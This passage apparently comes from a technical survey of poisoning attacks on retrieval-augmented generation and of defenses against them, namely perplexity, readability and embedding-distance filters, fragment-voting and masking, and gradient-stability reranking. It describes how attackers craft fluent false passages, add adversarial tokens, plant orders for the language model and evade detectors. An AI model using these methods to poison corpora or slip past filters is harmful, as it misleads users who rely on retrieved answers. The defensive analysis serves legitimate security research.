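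The pairs are noisy. Two people checked a sample of 120, and one found that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of cases, the other in only 58%. Pairs in which both versions still support the claim would move the results towards 50%. The researchers also didn't check whether the edited claims conflicted with what the retrievers had learned in training, so the test can't measure how well a retriever does when it has already learned the fact that an edit reverses.

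Each test in an older benchmark, *NevIR* (2023), has two documents that differ only by a negation and two queries that each match a different one. A retriever succeeds only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. Karpukhin's retriever scored 6.5%, a retriever built on Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 19.0%, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6%. Of the retrievers that encode queries and passages separately, only GritLM-7B beat chance, scoring 39.0%.

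Scores below chance suggest that negation mostly doesn't affect how the retrievers rank documents. A retriever that ranks the same document first for both queries always fails, whereas random ranking sometimes gets both right.

Models that read the query and the documents together did much better. A Jina reranker scored 65.2%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which was given both documents to rank, scored 77.3%. So the texts contain the information about the negation, but most embeddings lose it. Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model can recognise falsehoods, because a model only has to match each document to the right query, and either document could be false.

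### Facts stored in the retriever

Many recent retrievers start from a language model that has learned many facts from its training text. Such a retriever scores a passage using its weights as well as the query and the passage, so it may have some information about whether a well-known claim is true.

Language models do seem to encode something like truth. *DePass* (2025) trained simple classifiers to separate truthful from untruthful prompts using the internal activations of Llama and Qwen models, and the classifiers' accuracy was often above 90% in the middle and later layers. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an explanation based on a small model they could analyse fully. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model predicts text better if it can tell whether what it is reading is true. Their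 small model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), however, argues that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

All three papers study language models rather than retrievers, whose training may weaken or preserve this information. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested retrievers directly. For each recorded fact, consisting of a subject, a relation and an answer, they wrote two one-sentence passages that were identical except that one gave the recorded answer and the other a different answer of the same type. Using the original language model's prediction layer, they measured how much more probable each retriever's representation made the recorded answer. They then checked whether this predicted the difference between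 the passages' retrieval scores.

The correlation was positive for all eight retrievers, ranging from 0.21 for the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues to 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, so stored knowledge accounted for between about 4% and 27% of the variation in the score differences. Every retriever also scored the recorded answer higher more than half the time.

The sample included only cases in which the representation already favoured the recorded answer, and all the answers were single tokens in template sentences. The results therefore can't tell us how often retrievers would prefer the truth in a real corpus, but they show that the France example is a poor illustration of the general problem, because the capital of France is an unusually well-known fact. A retriever built on a recent language model may well score the Berlin sentence slightly lower than the Paris one.

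This tendency favours familiar answers, whether or not they are true. Avigad and colleagues warn that it can bring up the outdated answer when a fact has changed, and that it favours the best-known answer when a question has several correct ones. They confirmed the second effect on a dataset of such questions.

The tendency also affects passages that only mention the familiar answer. In a second test, one passage stated the right relation with the alternative answer, and the other named the familiar answer with a different relation. The more strongly a retriever's representation favoured the familiar answer, the more its scores shifted towards the passage with the wrong relation, although the correlations were weaker (0.13 to 0.30).

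An attacker might be able to exploit this by naming the correct answer in the false passage, as in "Berlin has replaced Paris as the capital of France". CorruptRAG's passages already name the correct answer to call it outdated. Avigad and colleagues did not test whether naming the correct answer raises a false passage's score.

### Honest passages that look like poison

Demoting every passage that conflicts with a model's knowledge, or with other passages, would also demote some honest text. In medicine, for example, studies often disagree. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the BioGen track of TREC 2025, a public competition in which systems look for such disagreements. For each sentence of an answer, a system must find up to three PubMed articles that support it and up to three that contradict it. If it finds both kinds, the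 contradicting ones take priority.

Sahoo and colleagues give an example of contradicting articles, in which one study links a biomarker to a disease and another finds "no association after adjustment for confounders". On a stand-in dataset of scientific claims, their dense retrieval methods almost never found the contradicting articles. Their mean reciprocal rank was 0.023, where 1 means that the first correct result always ranks first and 0.5 that it always ranks second. A system based on keyword search reached 0.750. A defense that treats disagreement as a sign of poison would hide the articles that this task is meant to find.

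Mistakes in honest text are also hard to detect from the text alone. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested how well language models find the wrong words in a text. Most of its test cases required knowledge of the world, while some errors contradicted the surrounding context. The best F1 score for identifying the wrong words was 36.2%. The paper suggests that models mostly succeed when the context reveals the error. An attacker who writes a whole passage around one false claim can make the context agree with it.

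A retriever also can't detect intent from a page's text. A ten-year-old page naming the most popular programming language of its time may be identical to one that someone planted yesterday to promote that language. An operator may want to demote both, since both would mislead a user who asks about today. But the old page correctly answers questions about its own period, and a rule would need the page's date to determine which questions it can answer.

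Abrishamchian and colleagues hold that a retriever should return what the corpus supports, even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In their benchmark, they count resistance to the edited documents as a flaw, but someone defending against poisoning might find it useful. The two goals conflict whenever a corpus contains true information that the model hasn't seen.

The argument's conclusion therefore holds best for claims that a model could not have learned. For well-known facts, a rule can use the knowledge in the model's weights. Zou's target answer, for example, is that Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI. A model that has learned that Sam Altman holds the post could demote this claim, but it would also demote a true report that someone had succeeded him. The argument shows that such a rule would demote some true passages, but not how many. If true passages rarely contradict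 what a model has learned, an operator might accept losing a few of them to keep out many falsehoods.

### Training a retriever on falsehoods

Suppose a developer follows the suggestion about hard negatives and trains on the question about the capital of France, with the Paris sentence as the relevant passage and the Berlin sentence as the irrelevant one. Because the two passages have nearly equal scores, the loss that Karpukhin and colleagues minimise starts near 0.69, and it falls only if training moves the two embeddings apart. Developers who use the cosine as the score usually divide it by a small constant before computing the loss. With Adeola's constant of 0.05, a score gap of 0.1 becomes 2, which lowers the loss to 0.13. By the bound above, a gap of 0.1 requires a cosine of 0.995 or lower between the two passages.

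The passage encoder has to separate the falsehood from the truth without seeing the question. Given only the sentence "Berlin is the capital of France", it must produce an embedding that is further from questions about the French capital than the embedding of the same sentence about Paris. The two sentences have the same topic, grammar and style, so the encoder can separate them only if its weights store the fact that Paris is the capital. Rejecting a sentence that places Mount Everest in Spain requires another stored fact, so the training data become a list of facts that the developer considers true.

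The encoder might learn something more general, such as a direction in the embedding that separates true statements from false ones. But the small model that Ravfogel and colleagues studied learned to do this only after it had memorised individual facts. If retrievers learn similarly, training could help them use facts they already store, but it could not supply facts they have never seen.

Experiments on related problems give limited encouragement. Adeola trained an embedding model on about 67,000 texts, each with a rewording that kept the facts and a near copy with one fact changed. The goal was for the original to be closer to the rewording than to the altered copy. This was true for 0.42% of test examples before training and 29.37% after. But training also reduced the share of correct results when the model searched a collection for other versions of the same text, from 98.84% to 88.36%.

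This model also learned nothing about which facts are true. It learned to detect when a text departs from a reference text, so if the reference were false, it would favor false rewordings. Its training would help against poison only where someone supplied a trusted text for comparison.

Fine-tuning on negation has similar problems. van den Elsen and colleagues raised one retriever's success rate on the *NevIR* pairs to about 50%, but the improvement didn't carry over to another dataset whose queries contain negations, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?". The version that did best on negation had a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.06 on ordinary MS MARCO searches, compared with 0.20 for a version the researchers chose to balance the two tasks. The fine-tuned retriever became worse at matching exact terms and returned documents about famous people other than the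 one in the query.

New and private facts are the hardest case. Suppose a company issued a memo last week raising its hotel booking limit from €150 to €180, and someone plants another memo giving the limit as €300. The retriever has no basis for scoring the correct memo higher, because its training data contained neither figure. If the data had included the old limit as the true answer, the retriever would tend to score the correct memo lower as well. As Avigad and colleagues point out, a preference for answers the model already encodes can help a user who wants a single known answer, but retrieval is least necessary in that case.

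If the company retrained the retriever after each change, it would have to re-embed its whole corpus each time, because a new passage encoder produces different embeddings. For Karpukhin's Wikipedia index, that would mean 21 million passages. The company would also need a trusted record of the current facts to label the training pairs. With that record, it could check new passages against it or have the system answer from it, without retraining the retriever.

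## Can filters on text or embeddings spot fluent poison?

A filter can catch poison without checking whether its claims are true, as long as the poison differs from honest text in some other way. Zhong's gibberish passages differed enough that GPT-2 separated them from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. The filters below measure how predictable a passage is, how well it reads, or where its embedding lies, and each assumes that an attacker's passage will be unusual in that respect.

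### Perplexity

A perplexity filter scores every passage and removes those above a threshold, usually set so that nearly all of a sample of honest documents pass. This assumes that an attacker can only get a passage retrieved by using words that a language model rates as improbable.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions and on FiQA, a collection of 57,638 financial documents. Their attacker takes an irrelevant document and adds or rewrites text until a retriever returns it. The table gives the perplexities they measured with GPT-2. The ranges for token search cover four retrievers.

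| Text | Natural Questions | FiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 143 | 143 |
| Token search, tokens in one place | 113 to 5,726 | 86 to 466 |
| Token search, tokens spread through the document | 392 to 12,021 | 252 to 1,095 |
| Copy of the question added | 119 | 100 |
| AdvRAGgen, a language model trained to rewrite the document | 74 | 53 |

Token search mostly produced the high values that the filter needs. But it gave only 113 and 86 against the retriever multilingual E5, and 113 against GTE Large on FiQA. All three values are below the figure for unpoisoned text, although the search did not reward fluency. The two readable attacks were below that figure everywhere, so a threshold that caught them would also remove the average unpoisoned document.

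The table gives the same average perplexity for clean Wikipedia passages and clean financial documents, which is unlikely to be exactly right. Qian measured only 28.4 for clean Natural Questions passages with the same model. A few odd documents can raise an average a lot, and so can differences in how a study splits and prepares the text. Operators therefore have to set the threshold on their own corpus, since Qian's limit of 50 would reject the average clean document in this table.

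In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to the problem of plain falsehoods. They attacked fact-checking systems, which retrieve passages about a claim and label the claim as supported or refuted. A language model wrote a passage of up to 50 words in favor of the wrong verdict, tested it on a stand-in fact-checker alongside honest passages from the web, and revised it until the verdict flipped or it ran out of attempts. The attacker had no access to the target's retriever. The finished passages began with a few short search queries, but even without them, 77% to 84% of the passages entered the top five on average, depending on the dense retriever.

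To test the perplexity filter, the researchers mixed one planted passage with the nine highest-ranked honest passages for each of 100 claims per dataset. They report an AUC of 0.23. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poison passage has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. At 0.23, the honest passage usually has the higher perplexity. At the threshold the researchers describe, the filter flagged more than 60% of the honest passages and missed more than 80% of the poison. In a similar setting, with one planted passage among ten retrieved, the attack flipped GPT-4o's verdict on 21% to 48% of claims.

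An operator could instead flag text that is too predictable. This would raise the AUC to 0.77, and the same threshold would catch more than 80% of the poison while flagging almost 40% of the clean passages. But the filter would mostly detect that a language model wrote the passage, which is also true of many clean pages. An attacker could also get past it by choosing less predictable words, since the filter sets no upper limit on perplexity. Adding an upper limit would still let through poison whose perplexity falls within the range of ordinary text.

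### Perplexity in pieces

Measuring perplexity over a whole passage can hide a short stretch of odd tokens. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, of which 90 have a probability of 1/30 each and ten, added by a token search, have a probability of 1/10,000 each. The passage's perplexity is about 54, which is high but not extreme. If all ten odd tokens are in the first half, the perplexity is about 96 for that half and 30 for the second.

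Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter on this idea. They split each retrieved passage into two chunks and take the logarithm of each chunk's perplexity, which I will write as f₁ and f₂:

difference = f₁ − f₂  maximum = max(f₁, f₂)

The defense computes the same two numbers for 1,000 random documents from the corpus. It flags any passage whose difference is in the top or bottom 2.5% of those documents, or whose maximum is in the top 2.5%. It also flags passages that are unusually similar to the question. The system retrieves 15 passages instead of five, removes the flagged ones and passes the best five that remain to the language model.

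The researchers tested the filter on the white-box version of Zou and colleagues' attack, which swaps tokens in the copied question and puts a fluent false answer after it. They compared the filter with an ordinary perplexity filter and one that scores the text in windows.

| Dataset | Whole-text perplexity: poison caught / honest text flagged | Perplexity in windows | Cheng's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
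| Natural Questions | 59.3% / 69.7% | 70.8% / 20.4% | 96.2% / 2.8% |
| MS MARCO | 58.4% / 39.6% | 71.5% / 19.7% | 92.4% / 3.9% |
| HotpotQA | 41.3% / 70.4% | 72.6% / 19.3% | 94.1% / 9.9% |

On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the whole-text filter flagged honest passages more often than poison. Its false-positive rate on Natural Questions was 19.7% without an attack and higher with one, possibly because the poison left few honest passages in the retrieved set to count. Cheng's filter did far better, and using a different language model to compute perplexity changed its detection rate by less than three points. It also reportedly withstood two attacks designed to evade it.

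The chunk tests don't fully explain this result, because the researchers found that removing any one part of the filter made it noticeably worse. The similarity test is also hard to interpret. As described, its threshold comes from the same 1,000 random documents. In a corpus of 2.7 million documents, about 67,000 would exceed a top-2.5% cutoff for any given question, including practically every passage a retriever returns. The filter would then remove nearly everything retrieved. Since it flagged only 2.8% of honest passages, the researchers presumably set the threshold in some other way.

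Cheng and colleagues also give a proof that the filter protects the system's answers, but the proof multiplies the miss rates of the three tests, which is only right if the misses are independent. If each test missed 20% of poison, the proof would give a combined miss rate of 0.8%. A passage that reads smoothly from start to finish will probably pass both perplexity tests, and in the worst case all three tests would miss the same 20%.

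More importantly, the chunk tests look for a boundary between two kinds of text, and a passage by a single writer on a single subject has none. If its chunk scores follow the same distribution as those of honest documents, the filter will flag it only as often as it flags honest documents. The thresholds limit that rate to at most 7.5% for the two perplexity tests together. Fluent attacks may already be almost this hard to detect. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) tested a detector based on how much perplexity varies within a text, and it caught almost none of the adversarial passages.

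### Readability and style

Text that repeats a word over and over can have low perplexity and still look absurd. BEAST, an earlier attack that builds text from likely tokens, produced phrases such as "Can Netflix Netflix be watched for Netflix prices?" when Zhang and colleagues adapted it to poison a corpus.

They therefore asked GPT-4o to rate each passage's readability from 0 to 5 and rejected those below 2. This cutoff would reject about 3% of the real documents in MS MARCO. They compared this filter with a perplexity filter that used Qwen3-8B and set its threshold at the 99th percentile of real documents.

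They then designed an attack to get past both. It starts with the text that the attacker wants retrieved and adds about 30 tokens, one at a time. At each step, a language model proposes likely next tokens, and the attack keeps the ten best candidates. The score combines similarity to a set of target questions with readability, measured by how strongly Llama 3.1 favors "Yes" over "No" when asked "Is this text readable?" The attacker must be able to send text to the retriever's embedding model but doesn't need its weights. Generating one passage takes less than two minutes on a single graphics processor.

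| Attack on retrieval | Caught by the perplexity filter | Caught by the readability filter |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 40.0% | 81.8% |
| Adversarial decoding | 13.3% | 0.0% |

The readability filter improves detection of BEAST passages, which shows that a fluency constraint alone doesn't make poison hard to detect. It caught none of the text optimised for readability, but the samples were probably small. The researchers used ten trigger words with three passages each, and 13.3% and 40.0% are exactly 4 and 12 out of 30. The 81.8% figure must come from a different count, because no whole number out of 30 gives it. If the true detection rate were 10%, a sample of 30 would still contain no detections about 4% of the time.

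The zero also depends on the cutoff. The attack stops rewarding readability once its internal score reaches 0.05. In a separate check on other texts, GPT-4o gave those scoring 0.05 an average of 2.10, just above the cutoff of 2, while three student volunteers gave them 3.92. A stricter cutoff would therefore catch more of these passages but also reject more honest documents. The attacker could respond by requiring a higher score, since GPT-4o gave texts at 0.15 an average of 3.55. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much this would reduce the attack's retrieval success.

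At the chosen level of readability, the passages were retrieved only slightly less often. For questions that contained one of the trigger words, such as "Netflix", the readable passages reached the top five 46.0% of the time against Contriever, compared with 53.0% for BEAST. Against GTE-Qwen2, a newer retriever, the rates were 23.5% and 24.0%. These passages carried an order to the language model ("always say…") rather than a false claim, and a readability filter has no basis for rejecting a clearly written order.

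In a second experiment, the researchers added each of 20 articles from a fake news collection to MS MARCO and had GPT-4o write questions about the article's topic without showing it the article. The unmodified articles reached the top ten for 8.5% of questions with Contriever and 18.0% with each of the two other retrievers. Adding about 30 tokens raised the rates to between 39.0% and 48.5%. The unmodified articles did much worse than Zou's made-up passages, probably because they were not written to answer a particular question. An attacker who only reuses existing false articles therefore reaches few users, and has a reason either to optimise the text, which a filter might notice, or to write a new passage for each question.

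Another approach is to train a classifier on known falsehoods. Wu and colleagues tested FakeWatch, which was trained to distinguish stories flagged by fact-checkers from news published by sources such as the BBC and the World Health Organization. Without training it further, they ran it on 500 of their planted passages and 500 honest ones from each dataset, and it labelled nearly all the planted passages as real.

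This may be because different language models write false passages in different styles. For the claim that KFC has no store in Kentucky, GPT-4o invented a state regulation that closed the restaurants, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a breaking news story in which KFC's chief executive admits the restaurants were film sets. In a passage about 5G and the coronavirus, Mistral Small even described its own source as "fictional" and its data as "fabricated". A person would reject some of these at a glance, so the failure reflects the weakness of this classifier as much as the difficulty of the problem. A current language model might do better on absurd claims, but only by using its knowledge of the world, which has the same limits as facts stored in a retriever.

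Wu and colleagues also tested whether planted passages could be identified by how many words retrieved passages share with each other. The planted passages overlapped with each other about as much as the honest ones did, because the writer of the planted passages had worked from honest passages on the same claim.

### Where the embedding lies

A passage that reads normally may still have an unusual embedding. The simplest test measures the embedding's length, since Zhong's passages scored high largely by having long vectors. This test works only for retrievers that use the dot product and only against attacks that exploit length.

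Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, examined a different attack on medical question answering. The attacker writes a likely question and appends any text, such as a fake patient record or a treatment recommendation. Across 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, question set and appended text, the passage ranked in the top two for 58% to 100% of questions.

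The researchers explain this with a property they call orthogonal augmentation. If the question q and the appended text t have nearly perpendicular embeddings, then the embedding of the two joined together is roughly f(q) + v, where v is perpendicular to f(q). The score is then

f(q) · (f(q) + v) = f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

so the passage scores about as high as the question would against itself. Honest documents score much lower. On one set of medical exam questions, the average score with Contriever was 0.98 for the five best honest documents and 3.49 for the question against itself. The angle between a question and its best honest documents was around 70° with Contriever and 41° to 53° with a retriever trained on medical text.

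This leaves the poison in a region of the embedding space where honest documents are rare. To detect it, the defender collects documents that are known to be clean and relevant to the questions that need protection. Let μ be the average of their embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. The detector gives a new document with embedding x the score

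s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Unlike ordinary distance, it gives more weight to shifts in directions where clean documents hardly vary. Suppose the clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.3 in one direction and 0.05 in another. A document 0.2 away from the average in the first direction scores (0.2/0.3)² ≈ 0.4, but one 0.2 away in the second scores (0.2/0.05)² = 16. Embeddings have hundreds of directions, and a small sample can show no variation in some of them, so the researchers blend Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix. They flag any document that scores higher than 95% of the clean ones.

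The detector caught nearly all the poison in almost every combination, and more than 95% of passages from Zou and colleagues' attack. This is the best result for any filter described here, and the detector runs when a document enters the corpus, before it can reach a user. The vector-length test separated the two groups only with Contriever, whose embeddings get longer as documents do.

But every passage in Xian and colleagues' test combined a question with appended text that was mostly unrelated to it, and the detector finds that combination. A textbook-style paragraph that gives the wrong dose contains no question. Adeola's near copies, each with one fact changed, had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals, so such a paragraph would normally lie among the clean documents. The detector would flag it only if the changed fact moved the embedding in a direction where clean documents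 barely vary. This is possible, but none of these studies measured whether it happens.

The detector also needs clean documents about every subject that matters. An honest document about a new disease would be far from all of them, so the detector might flag it just because its subject is new.

A simpler filter could flag passages that contain the question's exact words, but Wu and colleagues used search queries as their prefix partly to avoid such a filter. Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions before retrieval, and in most cases the poison still reached the top two results about 80% of the time. The attacker therefore only has to guess what a question means.

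### Ten thousand false alarms

In Wu's perplexity test, one passage in ten was poison. Cheng and colleagues planted five poison passages per question and retrieved 15, so up to a third of the retrieved passages could be poison. An operator who screens a whole corpus faces a very different proportion.

Suppose a corpus has a million honest documents and five poison passages, and a filter catches every poison passage with a false-positive rate of 1%. It then raises 10,000 false alarms and five true ones, so about one alarm in 2,000 is real. If a person needs two minutes to check each document, reviewing them takes about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. In general,

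odds that a flagged passage is poison = (poison ÷ honest documents) × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

For half of the flagged passages in this example to be poison, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.0005%. The thresholds above give false-positive rates of about 1% for Zhang's perplexity filter, 3% for the readability filter and 5% for the embedding detector. In the perplexity test by Wu and colleagues, the filter caught less than 20% of the poison and flagged more than 60% of the clean passages, so a flagged passage was less likely to be poison than one picked at random.

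Requiring two filters to agree before flagging a document would reduce false alarms if their mistakes were independent. Two filters that each wrongly flag 1% of clean documents would then both flag only 100 in a million. But their mistakes probably overlap, because a document full of jargon, typing errors or bits of tables is likely to score as unusual on both. Requiring agreement would also catch less poison, since two filters that each catch 80% of it would both flag only 64% if their misses were independent.

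False alarms are less of a problem for a filter that runs when a user asks a question. Nobody has to review them, because the system can discard flagged passages and use the next ones. When there was no attack, Cheng's filter removed 2.5% to 6.3% of legitimate passages on the three datasets in the table, and the system still answered at least 99.8% of the test questions correctly. The test had 100 questions per dataset, all with a definite short answer. Losing passages would matter more for a question that only one document in the corpus can answer, particularly if that document is written in an unusual style. This could happen to technical material, which in Thornton's figures has roughly twice the perplexity of ordinary web text.

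A filter can be too eager even in this position. Cheng and colleagues also tested TrustRAG, which groups the retrieved passages by how similar they are and then checks the groups for signs of manipulation. It caught 92% to 98% of the poison from Zou's attack but flagged 55% to 69% of the honest passages too. Honest passages about the same question resemble each other, so similarity between passages is weak evidence that one person planted them. (These are a competitor's measurements, and TrustRAG's developers might have tuned it differently.)

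### Do fluent attacks leave traces?

Cheng and colleagues argue that poison can't be entirely inconspicuous, because it has to resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. The results support this for many current attacks. Adding the question to a passage makes its score implausibly high, joining two texts leaves a detectable break between them, and optimising for low perplexity can make the text repetitive. Filters that catch these signs would stop a good share of the attacks in the literature, including some that get past an ordinary perplexity filter.

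However, a passage doesn't need an unusually high score to be retrieved, so an attacker who knows about the similarity test can aim for a lower one. In Pathak and Sharma's corpus, a passage needed about 0.68 to reach the top ten, so one that scored 0.72 would have been retrieved without being closer to the question than the honest passages around it. In the medical study, the honest documents were so far from the questions that the poison scored much higher than it needed to. A question's score against itself was more than three times the score of its best honest documents with Contriever, and about 1.5 to 2.2 times with the medical retriever.

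Zou's passages were retrieved about half as often on two of the three datasets when they lacked the copied question. A filter that removes passages containing the question could therefore halve the retrieval of this kind of poison on those two datasets, even if it never detects a plain falsehood, but it would make almost no difference on HotpotQA. It would also remove honest pages that quote a question and then answer it, as help pages and forums do.

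A plain relevant falsehood need not show any of these signs. Its author plants one passage, doesn't copy the question and has no second text to join, so the passage doesn't suspiciously resemble the question or other planted passages. The only remaining evidence may be how it was written. Wu's passages, for example, have low perplexity because a language model wrote them, but a false paragraph typed by a person would not show this sign.

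The other weakness of Wu's passages was that many cited invented sources. One attributed its claim about the coronavirus and cold temperatures to a World Health Organization press release from March 2023. A filter that reads only the passage can't tell whether the press release exists, but a person can check the organization's website.

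## What do hardened retrievers and rerankers stop?

A plain, relevant falsehood can pass a filter because neither its text nor its embedding is unusual. Other defenses keep every document in the corpus and change how the system ranks them. Some alter the retriever's scoring, and others add a reranker, which rescores the passages the retriever returns and passes on only the best.

Most of these defenses assume that a poison passage ranks highly only because the attacker added a few tokens or a sentence to text that the retriever would not otherwise have returned. If so, splitting the passage, hiding parts of it or adding noise should make its score fall sharply. A legitimate passage is about the subject throughout, so it should keep most of its score.

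### Cutting documents up and covering parts of them

Pathmanathan and colleagues built two defenses on this assumption. The first, RAGPart, splits every document into N fragments and embeds each one separately. It then averages the embeddings within every possible group of k fragments. With N = 5 and k = 3 there are ten groups, so each document gets ten embeddings instead of one. The system runs one search per group and returns the documents that appear most often in the ten lists of top results.

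This works because a fragment of a document usually has an embedding similar to that of the whole. Contriever learns this directly because its training treats a random part of a document as a match for the rest. The researchers saw the same tendency in retrievers trained in other ways.

Suppose an attacker adds text to one of the five fragments so that it scores 0.9 for the question and the other four score 0.1. With the dot product, a group's score is the average of its fragments' scores, so a group of three that contains the poisoned fragment scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.37. A clean document whose fragments all score 0.5 ranks above it in every search.

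With two poisoned fragments, a group that contains both scores 0.63 and wins. The number of such groups is

C(N, k) − C(N − n, k) − n × C(N − n, k − 1)

where n is the number of poisoned fragments and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first term counts all groups, the second removes those with no poisoned fragment, and the third removes those with exactly one. For N = 5, k = 3 and n = 2, this gives 10 − 1 − 2 × 3 = 3. The poison wins three searches out of ten, short of a majority. With three poisoned fragments it would win seven.

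The calculation assumes that averaging always drowns out a single poisoned fragment. An attacker could break this assumption with a fragment whose embedding has an extremely large norm, but Pathmanathan and colleagues expect that to be hard to produce and easy to notice. The threshold falls as the attacker plants more documents. With d poison documents, each must win fewer than 1/(d + 1) of the groups, so the defense tolerates three wins out of ten per document when there are two documents but not when there are three.

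A simpler method would join the text of the three fragments and embed the result. The poison then stays in the embedded text, and the researchers count nine of the ten groups as poisoned. In their tests on FiQA's financial documents, this method with majority voting let their strongest attack through for 57% to 77% of questions, compared with 4% to 14% for RAGPart.

The second defense, RAGMask, works when a question arrives. The system retrieves more passages than it needs, then hides each short stretch of each passage in turn and measures how far the passage's similarity to the question falls. It deletes any stretch that lowers the score by at least a set tolerance when hidden, then ranks the passages again using the remaining text. RAGMask doesn't change the stored index, whereas RAGPart needs ten times as many vectors, or 210 million for Karpukhin's Wikipedia passages. But RAGMask has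 to run the retriever on every masked version, which adds 100 embeddings per question if it checks ten 100-token passages and hides ten tokens at a time.

### How the two defenses performed

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defenses against four attacks on Natural Questions and FiQA, using four retrievers. Two attacks searched for tokens, and a third copied the question into the document. For the fourth, AdvRAGgen, they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to rewrite a document so that the retriever would return it. The training rewarded rewrites that stayed close to the original's meaning and scored high for the question, and penalised copying the question's wording. They trained the attack against Contriever, but it also worked on the other three retrievers.

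The table gives the results on Natural Questions, averaged over the four retrievers. An attack counts as successful here if the retriever returns at least one poisoned document, regardless of what a language model would then do with it.

| Result | No defense | RAGPart (N = 5, k = 3) | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token search, tokens in one place | 44% | under 1% | 3% |
| Token search, tokens spread out | 40% | 3% | 6% |
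| Copy of the question added | 71% | 1% | 6% |
| AdvRAGgen | 80% | 5% | 7% |
| No attack: at least one relevant document returned | 74% | 49% | 61% |

Both defenses stopped nearly all of the poison, including the two readable attacks that a perplexity filter misses. On multilingual E5, lengthening the token search from 30 rounds to 100 increased the undefended success rate from 16% to 90%, but neither defense let through more than 6% at any search length tested.

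The last row is less encouraging. The researchers describe the loss of ordinary retrieval as minimal, but with RAGPart, a third of the questions that had retrieved a relevant document no longer did. On ANCE, the weakest retriever, the share of questions that retrieved one fell from 55% to 18%. RAGMask did better, but it has a similar problem. For example, a passage about New Zealand actors is relevant to a question about Sauron only because one sentence says that Sala Baker played him. Hiding that sentence would sharply lower the passage's score, so RAGMask might delete it even though the user needs it.

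Setting a higher tolerance reduces this damage but lets more poison through. In a test on FiQA with AdvRAGgen and a mask of ten tokens, the attack succeeded 7% of the time at a tolerance of 0.01, and the retriever found a relevant document for 66% of questions, compared with 74% without the defense. At 0.1, ordinary retrieval recovered fully, but the attack succeeded 49% of the time. At 0.5, the method should delete almost nothing, yet the reported attack success rate is 57%, compared with 95% without the defense. Some of the reported protection may therefore not come from masking.

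All four attacks begin with documents picked at random, which are almost never about the question. AdvRAGgen writes fluently, but its training rewards it for keeping the content of an irrelevant document, so any match to the question still comes from what it adds. The test shows that the defenses can undo such additions. It doesn't measure how they handle passages that match the question without them, and the researchers concede that the defenses would fail on those passages.

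### Shaking the passage

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) looks for fragility in the retriever's gradients. Given a question and a passage, it randomly hides some of the passage's tokens or switches off some of the retriever's internal units, and computes the similarity score. It then calculates the gradient, a vector g that describes how the score would respond to small changes in a few of the retriever's weights. ProGRank repeats this process 20 times with different random changes.

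If the score rests on evidence throughout the passage, the 20 gradients should be alike. If it depends on a few tokens, the gradient should change whenever one of them disappears. One measure of agreement is

consistency = ‖average of g‖ / √(average of ‖g‖²)

Two runs that both give (1, 0) have a consistency of 1. If one gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, and the consistency falls to 0.71. A second measure, dispersion, records how far the least stable runs stray from the average. ProGRank turns both into penalties:

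new score = similarity − gate × (dispersion penalty + consistency penalty)

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to concentrate the correction on high-scoring passages. It is the sigmoid of the difference between the passage's score and a high score for that question. Because the scores are cosines, this difference is usually a few tenths at most, so the gate stays near 0.5 for every passage. With the published settings, the dispersion penalty is about 1.4 for a passage whose least stable runs deviate by 20% and 2.4 for one whose least stable runs deviate by 30%. The gate roughly halves that gap, but the remaining difference of about 0.5 is still larger than most differences in relevance between candidates, so ProGRank ranks largely by stability.

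The researchers took 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and added poison to a pool of 50 clean passages for each question. They used a fifth of the questions to choose settings and the rest to test the answers of three small language models. The attacks were PoisonedRAG (by Zou and colleagues), Joint-GCG and LIAR-RAG, which, like Joint-GCG, tunes tokens against both the retriever and the language model.

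In the ranking tests, ProGRank pushed the poison far down. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, only about 30% of the top-50 lists contained any poison. The pool had 50 clean passages, so in the other roughly 70% of lists, every clean passage outranked every poison passage.

Yin and colleagues also ran three other defenses in the same setup. GRADA reranks passages by their similarity to each other. GMTP finds the tokens that contribute most to a passage's score and uses a language model to estimate how likely they are in that position. RAGuard is a layered defense that repeatedly generates answers with one passage left out. A language model judged whether each answer stated the attacker's false claim, and the table shows the average over the three attacks.

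| Defense | Judged ASR, HotpotQA | Judged ASR, Natural Questions | Judged ASR, MS MARCO | F1 on HotpotQA, no attack | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 75.6% | 89.1% | 0.440 | – |
| GRADA | 8.1% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 0.251 | 0.9 |
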